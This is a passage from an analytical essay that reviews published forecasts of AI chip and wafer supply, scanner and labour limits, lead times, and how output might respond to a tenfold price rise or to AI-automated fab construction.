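AI companies could afford much larger payments. Giving $100,000 to each of 10,000 nearby households would cost $1 billion, about what a gigawatt of AI capacity earns in a month at current rents, or in three days at ten times the rent. Companies can't legally pay people for their votes, but they could offer cheaper electricity, a share of the revenue, or a payment to every household if a project goes ahead. Some residents would still refuse, and others would suspect that the company might leave before paying. At ten times the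 price, developers would probably win over many towns that now say no. They need only some of these towns and can choose those where the offer is most welcome.

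## Published estimates of the limit on chip output

Most published forecasts of AI chip output estimate how far producers will expand at roughly ordinary prices. Very few estimate what producers could make in an all-out effort, which a tenfold price would pay for. Output has matched or beaten the main forecasts from 2023 to 2025. TSMC built packaging lines faster than it had planned, and AI companies took over wafers that used to go into phones. That shift can't continue much longer, because AI will soon use most of TSMC's 3 nm output.

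### Counting wafers and scanners in 2023

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, multiplied the odds of ten steps they thought were necessary for AI to do most human work cheaply. They gave a 46% chance to one of these steps, making enough chips and electricity. Sanders had advised chip companies before joining OpenAI.

They did not know how many chips such an AI workforce would need, so they treated seven cases as equally likely, from under 100,000 wafers to over a billion. If chips last five years, factories must make a fifth of the total each year. The table shows the five middle cases, with growth measured from the 20,000 wafers a year they estimated Nvidia was using in early 2023.

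| AI wafers per year | Growth needed for 15 years | Their odds of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | none | 99% |
| 200,000 | 17% a year | 90% |
| 2 million | 36% a year | 50% |
| 20 million | 58% a year | 10% |
| 200 million | 85% a year | 5% |

AI is reaching the wafer volumes in this table much sooner than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. Epoch AI's figures imply that the four largest AI chip designers used about 350,000 leading-edge wafers in 2025. If AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, it will use roughly 1 million 3 nm wafers in the first year and 2.2 million in the second. These figures include the processors and network chips that go with AI chips. Even so, AI would pass 2 million wafers in 2027, about 11 years before the date to which they gave even odds.

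They had anticipated this possibility. They thought Nvidia could in theory grow about a hundredfold by displacing phones and laptops, because it used so few of the world's 2 million leading-edge wafers. They were more pessimistic about building enough fabs to raise chip production a hundredfold, which they said would take many years even if AI chips earned enormous returns. If they meant total production, recent growth supports their claim. World output of leading-edge wafers grew from about 2 million in 2022 to 3.2–3.5 million in 2025, or roughly 19% a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take about 26 years.

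Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also estimated capacity from the number of scanners. They assumed that an EUV scanner exposes 160 wafers an hour, runs 84% of the time, and exposes each wafer 20 times:

160 × 0.84 × 8,760 hours ÷ 20 ≈ 59,000 wafers a year

One paper estimates that half of the world's 150 scanners could supply about 2 million wafers a year, which agrees with its other estimate. But at the paper's assumed rate, 75 scanners would supply 4.4 million, so the two methods agree less well than the paper suggests. Real scanners run much more slowly than the assumed 160 wafers an hour, which may explain most of the gap.

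Their best evidence on prices is the chip shortage that began in 2020. Carmakers lost an estimated $210 billion of revenue in 2021 for lack of chips, yet chip supply took about three years to catch up, even though most car chips use older processes. Delivery times for some chipmaking tools reached 24 to 30 months. The comparison is imperfect because the revenue carmakers lost is not the amount they offered chipmakers. A foundry had little reason to build a fab for cheap chips that it expected to be plentiful again by the time the fab opened.

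### Epoch AI's projection for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether chip supply would let the largest AI training runs keep growing until 2030. It used TSMC's expansion plans, memory makers' forecasts and past growth in wafer capacity. Its median projection was that one company could devote 100 million H100-equivalents to a training run, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. If that company owned 20% of the world's AI chips and used 80% of those for training, the world would need about 625 million H100-equivalents to reach the median.

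| Input | Epoch AI's assumption in 2024 | Record since |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging capacity | 30–100% growth a year | about 108% a year, 2023 to 2026 |
| Number of AI chips made | 30–100% growth a year | about 56% a year |
| Leading-edge wafers | 5–20% growth a year | roughly 20–27% a year to 2025 |
| AI's share of leading-edge wafers | about 20% | 10–12% in 2025, just under 60% of 3 nm in 2026 |

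The wafer growth in the last column is uncertain because it is calculated from two estimates that Epoch AI made by different methods. The number of chips grew more slowly than packaging capacity, partly because newer chips need larger packages.

The projection that the world's stock of AI computing power will reach 625 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030 looks achievable. Sales would have to grow about 1.9-fold a year from 2025, and they have recently grown 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect the gap before Nvidia's Rubin chips began shipping.

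However, growth of 2.5-fold a year probably can't last until 2030. The chips sold by the end of 2025 need about 1.5 kilowatts of facility power per H100-equivalent, and Epoch AI finds that leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. If growth and efficiency gains both continued at these rates, the chips sold in 2030 alone would draw about 350 gigawatts. ASML's scanners will probably support only 100 to 200 gigawatts of new chips a year by then, which allows growth of 1.9- to 2.2-fold a year and is still enough for Epoch AI's median projection.

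Epoch AI was less successful at predicting the bottleneck. It expected power to limit AI first, followed by packaging and memory, and thought wafers were unlikely to be the main problem. CNAS reports that TSMC's chief executive said in 2026, "The bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption." Epoch AI had mentioned that Nvidia might outbid Apple for most leading-edge wafers, but left this out of its main projection.

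*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) applied these growth rates, 1.3- to 2-fold a year, to production at the time and got 7.4 million to 144 million AI chips a year in 2030. The low end already looks far too low. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Broadcom alone would supply 43% of the 7.4 million chips a year.

### Dean's forecast for *AI 2027*

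Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated the chip supply for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. He expected computing power per unit of chip area to grow 1.35-fold a year. He expected the area of AI chips produced, which is limited by packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), to grow 1.65-fold a year. Together these give about 2.25-fold annual growth in computing power.

He expected 11 million new H100-equivalents in 2025 and a total stock of 18 million by the end of the year, close to Epoch AI's later estimates of 13 million and 20 million. For 2026 he forecast sales of 25 million, compared with 32 million if the recent trend continues. But he expected the whole stock at the end of 2025 to need only 15 gigawatts, half of Epoch AI's estimate, so his forecasts of computing power are a better guide than his forecasts of electricity use.

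Dean also thought wafers were very unlikely to limit production before 2028. After that, he expected annual growth in chip production to fall from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold. Wafers were in short supply by spring 2026, at least a year and a half earlier than he expected, partly because packaging grew faster than he had assumed. With the slowdown he predicted, his forecast implies a stock of about 660 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2030, close to the total implied by Epoch AI's median.

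### Forecasts made in 2026

Newer forecasts focus more on scanners. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* builds on Patel's work and assumes about 700 EUV scanners by 2031. It calculates that, from 2026 onwards, they could make enough chips to draw 780 to 870 gigawatts in total, or 390 to 430 gigawatts if half their capacity went to AI. The forecast therefore expects slower growth than the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, which had projected 435 gigawatts by 2030.

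ASML's current plans would give fabs 700 scanners well before the end of 2030. At Patel's figure of 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, those plans would let fabs make chips for about 710 gigawatts from 2026 to 2030. To reach 435 gigawatts, including the 30 gigawatts of chips sold earlier, AI would need 57% of that capacity. This is physically possible, but fabs would have to shift a lot of capacity from other products. The energy research firm Enverus estimates that AI used only 20–25% of the world's EUV exposures in 2025, and expects that share to reach about 30% by 2030.

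Enverus forecasts that yearly AI chip production will reach 25 gigawatts in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. This is surprisingly low, since the world is already adding 15 to 30 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity in 2026. Part of the difference may be that Enverus counts only the power the chips draw, in which case 25 gigawatts of chips would need about 50 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. But even 50 gigawatts would require growth to slow sharply. Enverus expects most of AI's extra EUV capacity to come from new scanners, whereas AI companies have so far gained a lot of capacity by displacing other buyers.

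TSMC raised its five-year forecast of annual growth in AI accelerator revenue from the mid-40s to the mid-to-high 50s percent, according to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure*. Over five years, revenue would grow 6.4-fold at 45% a year and 9.5-fold at 57%. Like the other forecasts, this one is based on the demand and supply TSMC expects and does not estimate how much more TSMC could produce at a far higher price.

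### Skilled labour as the limit

In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (2025), Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt concluded that a shortage of skilled people would limit chip manufacturing over the next decade. They thought a significant expansion was plausible, but considered it unlikely that manufacturing growth alone would bring the world's cumulative computing above 10³⁶ operations by 2034.

The limit of 10³⁶ operations is extremely high. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, or 3 × 10²² in a year of continuous use at full speed, so reaching the limit would take about 30 trillion H100s running for a year. If sales of computing power grew 2.5-fold every year until the end of 2034, all the chips together could perform about 3 × 10³³ operations, or 0.3% of the limit. Sales would have to grow about fivefold every year to reach it by then. The limit helps to rule out some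 extreme scenarios for AI, but it is compatible with almost any estimate of how fast foundries and data centres could expand if prices rose tenfold.

A simpler calculation shows how training could limit growth. Suppose each experienced engineer can train *m* newcomers at a time, and training takes *T* years. After *t* years, the workforce can be at most

(1 + *m*)^(*t* ÷ *T*)

times its original size. If each engineer trains one newcomer over five years, the workforce can quadruple in ten years. If training takes three years, it can grow tenfold. TSMC's 3 nm capacity would grow about ninefold in ten years at its present 25% a year, so with five-year training, each engineer would have to handle more than twice as much capacity. These inputs are invented, and retirements and the time that engineers spend teaching would slow growth further.

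The American chip industry will need about 189,000 more workers between 2026 and 2030 and could fall 157,000 short, according to the Washington Examiner's *157,000 workers short*. Most of the jobs are for engineers and technicians. The Star's *Chip worker shortfall endangers factory revival* (2026) reports an analysis in which McKinsey, SEMI and the National Science Foundation warn that such shortages could delay new fabs. These forecasts are a poor guide to what would happen if pay rose severalfold, because higher pay would bring in engineers from other industries and persuade older workers to delay retirement.

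But experienced workers are harder to get by raising pay. CSET's *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* reports that the bottleneck for production-line jobs is often job-specific skill as well as formal education. Higher pay would therefore help more over five or ten years than in the first year.

### Longer lead times

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in AI computing would slow because larger projects take longer. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. Beyond that, it needs new data centres, then new power plants and fabs. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates for these larger projects with some fast recent projects.

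| Investment by one AI company | What it has to wait for | Epoch AI's estimate | A fast recent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | a data centre | 1–2 years | 4 months (Colossus) |
| $10–30 billion | a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years | under 16 months (946 megawatts at Colossus 2) |
| $30 billion | major upgrades to a fab | 2 years | about a year (part of TSMC's 3 nm expansion) |
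| $300 billion | a new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years | 15–20 months after announcement (planned, Tainan) |

The fast cases all had a head start, such as an existing building or an experienced local workforce, so their times are closer to the minimum than to what is typical. Epoch AI's estimate for a new fab also includes permits and preparation, which the Tainan figure may leave out.

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

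The delay depends heavily on whether investors commit to the whole expansion at once or in stages. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 factors of ten. If investors committed to all of it at once, an extra year for each factor of ten would delay it by less than two years. Epoch AI gets a delay of about five years because it has investors build one stage, wait to see what it earns and then decide on the next, so the delays add up. At ten times the price, investors would have much less reason to wait, because existing chips would already be earning very large profits. Epoch AI acknowledges that very large upfront spending could shorten lead times.

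Growth in computing power had not slowed by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was then using 10–15% of the world's AI computing power, a larger share than a year earlier. The world's stock tripled that year, so OpenAI's computing power more than tripled. But once the leading AI companies use most of the world's chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production allows.

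### What the forecasts imply about a tenfold price

The projections by Epoch AI, Dean, Europe 2031 and Enverus all start from existing plans, trends or expected equipment deliveries, so they provide a baseline but do not show how fast the industry could expand if prices rose tenfold. Epoch AI's 2024 study included an upper bound in which TSMC used all its capacity at 5 nm and below for AI chips, with enough packaging and memory to match. This raised the computing available for training about tenfold. But the bound included no additional wafers, and AI companies have since taken over much of the capacity that it reassigned to AI chips.

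The same study contains a better clue about new fabs. From 2014 to 2023, TSMC's capital expenditure grew 15% a year and its wafer capacity 8% a year. Epoch AI estimated that if spending grew 50% a year instead, capacity could grow 27% a year. If a tenfold price rise caused that change, capacity after five years would be 2.2 times what it would have been otherwise, an elasticity of 0.35. If new fabs take two years to build, capacity would grow faster for only three of those years, and the elasticity would be 0.21. TSMC's budget for 2026 is about 50% higher than its 2025 spending, but the company would have to keep raising spending at that rate, to about $310 billion in 2030.

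*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, makes a more explicit assumption. It describes the supply of AI computing as "highly inelastic" and makes fast expansion increasingly expensive. In models of this type, the extra cost of expansion rises as a power of the growth rate *g*:

extra cost ∝ *g*^χ

*GATE* sets the exponent χ at 4, with a range of 3 to 5, compared with 2 for ordinary capital. The cost of the last unit added then rises with *g*³. If that cost dominates the price, a tenfold price rise would pay for 10^(1/3), or about 2.2, times as much new capacity each year. The elasticity is 1 ÷ (χ − 1), or 0.33, with a range of 0.25 to 0.5. The values of χ are modelling choices rather than measurements, but the resulting elasticities are close to the five-year estimates for TSMC.

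*GATE* assumes that costs become significant when the stock of computing grows by more than about 50% a year. That was too pessimistic for 2025, when the stock tripled without making computing prohibitively expensive. But the model also makes rapid spending too easy. Epoch AI points out that the model's optimal investment in AI today is $25 trillion, which it calls dubious, and that the model does not explicitly include waiting times for fabs and data centres. If prices rose tenfold, an elasticity of 0.33 in the first year would more than double chip output, far more than TSMC or the memory makers could manage.

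*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) estimates that the industry supplies chips with a total peak performance of about 10²² operations a second each year. It suggests that power supply could expand to meet demand of 10²³ to 10²⁴ if AI were "sufficiently lucrative". That range is equivalent to 100 million to 1 billion H100s running at their 16-bit speed. The top of the range would be plausible by the early 2030s at recent growth rates, so supply could reach it without responding much to higher prices.

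### Could AI speed up the expansion?

All these forecasts could be too low if AI became good enough to design, build and run factories. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* describes a "chip production feedback loop", in which AI and robots build more chips, which run more AI and robots. It treats this separately from the feedback loops in which AI writes better software or designs better chips. Forethought expects all three loops to reach physical limits eventually, but thinks one or more of them could make AI progress very fast before then.

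The clearest case for rapid growth is how much a fab could earn. A $20 billion fab processing 30,000 wafers a month brings in about $6 billion a year at $17,000 a wafer. At ten times the price, its revenue would cover its construction cost in four months. If labour were the only other limit, and AI and robots could do the work, owners could build new fabs as fast as machines and materials arrived, and robots could make those too. An AI system that had learned to tune one etching machine could be copied to thousands of others, whereas a human engineer has to train each successor.

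Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that AI would easily remove the physical limits. They argue that large projects take a long time and depend on scarce resources. They also expect the first human-level AI to arrive late and be expensive, and doubt that it would quickly solve logistical problems that thousands of smart people have worked on for decades.

Chipmaking has many delays that better thinking can't remove. A wafer takes three to four months to go through a leading-edge fab, and engineers need real wafers to discover defects that nobody has predicted. If AI helped a new fab remove 80% of its remaining defects in each four-month cycle, instead of 40%, reducing defects from 1 to 0.1 per square centimetre would take about six months instead of a year and a half. But building the fab and getting its scanners would take as long as before.

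New chip designs face a similar delay. Negele's *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline* examines the steps from a finished design to mass production, because their speed determines how quickly more computing can lead to still more computing. Even if AI designed a chip instantly and the first version worked, making and installing the chips would take about a year before AI running on them could start designing their successors.

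Economists would describe the disagreement as one about how well labour can replace machines. Suppose labour accounts for a quarter of a fab's costs, and output follows a standard formula:

output = labour^0.25 × capital^0.75

If AI gave chip fabs ten times as much labour but they kept the same machines, chip output would rise 1.8-fold. If the toolmakers that build the machines also had ten times as much labour, and fabs eventually had 1.8 times as many machines, output would rise 2.7-fold. Giving the toolmakers' suppliers ten times as much labour too would bring the increase to 3.8-fold. If the same happened throughout the supply chain, output would approach ten times its original level, though each stage would take years.

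This formula assumes that extra labour can always partly make up for missing machines. Over a few months that is mostly false in a fab, where no number of engineers can print a wafer without a scanner. Over ten years it becomes more reasonable, because better engineers could redesign a process to use fewer exposures or help Zeiss make mirrors faster. AI would therefore have close to no effect in the first year, even if Forethought is right about the long run.

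The finding that skilled people are the main limit strengthens the case for AI, since AI might replace the scarcest workers. It would help less if scanners, construction or materials were the limit. Much of the scarce skill is also manual, such as repairing a machine or polishing a mirror, so AI's effect depends heavily on robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of cheap, capable robots by 2043 at 60%, assuming that human-level AI already existed. They noted that Tesla took 13 years to go from launching its first car to making a million in a year.

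If AI without good robots raised the growth of leading-edge capacity by a quarter, from 25% to just over 31% a year, output would be 28% higher after five years and 63% higher after ten than if growth had stayed at 25%. A sceptic could accept those figures, but Forethought's feedback loop could produce several times more output by year ten. That would happen only if capable robots arrived early enough to build factories that take years to finish.
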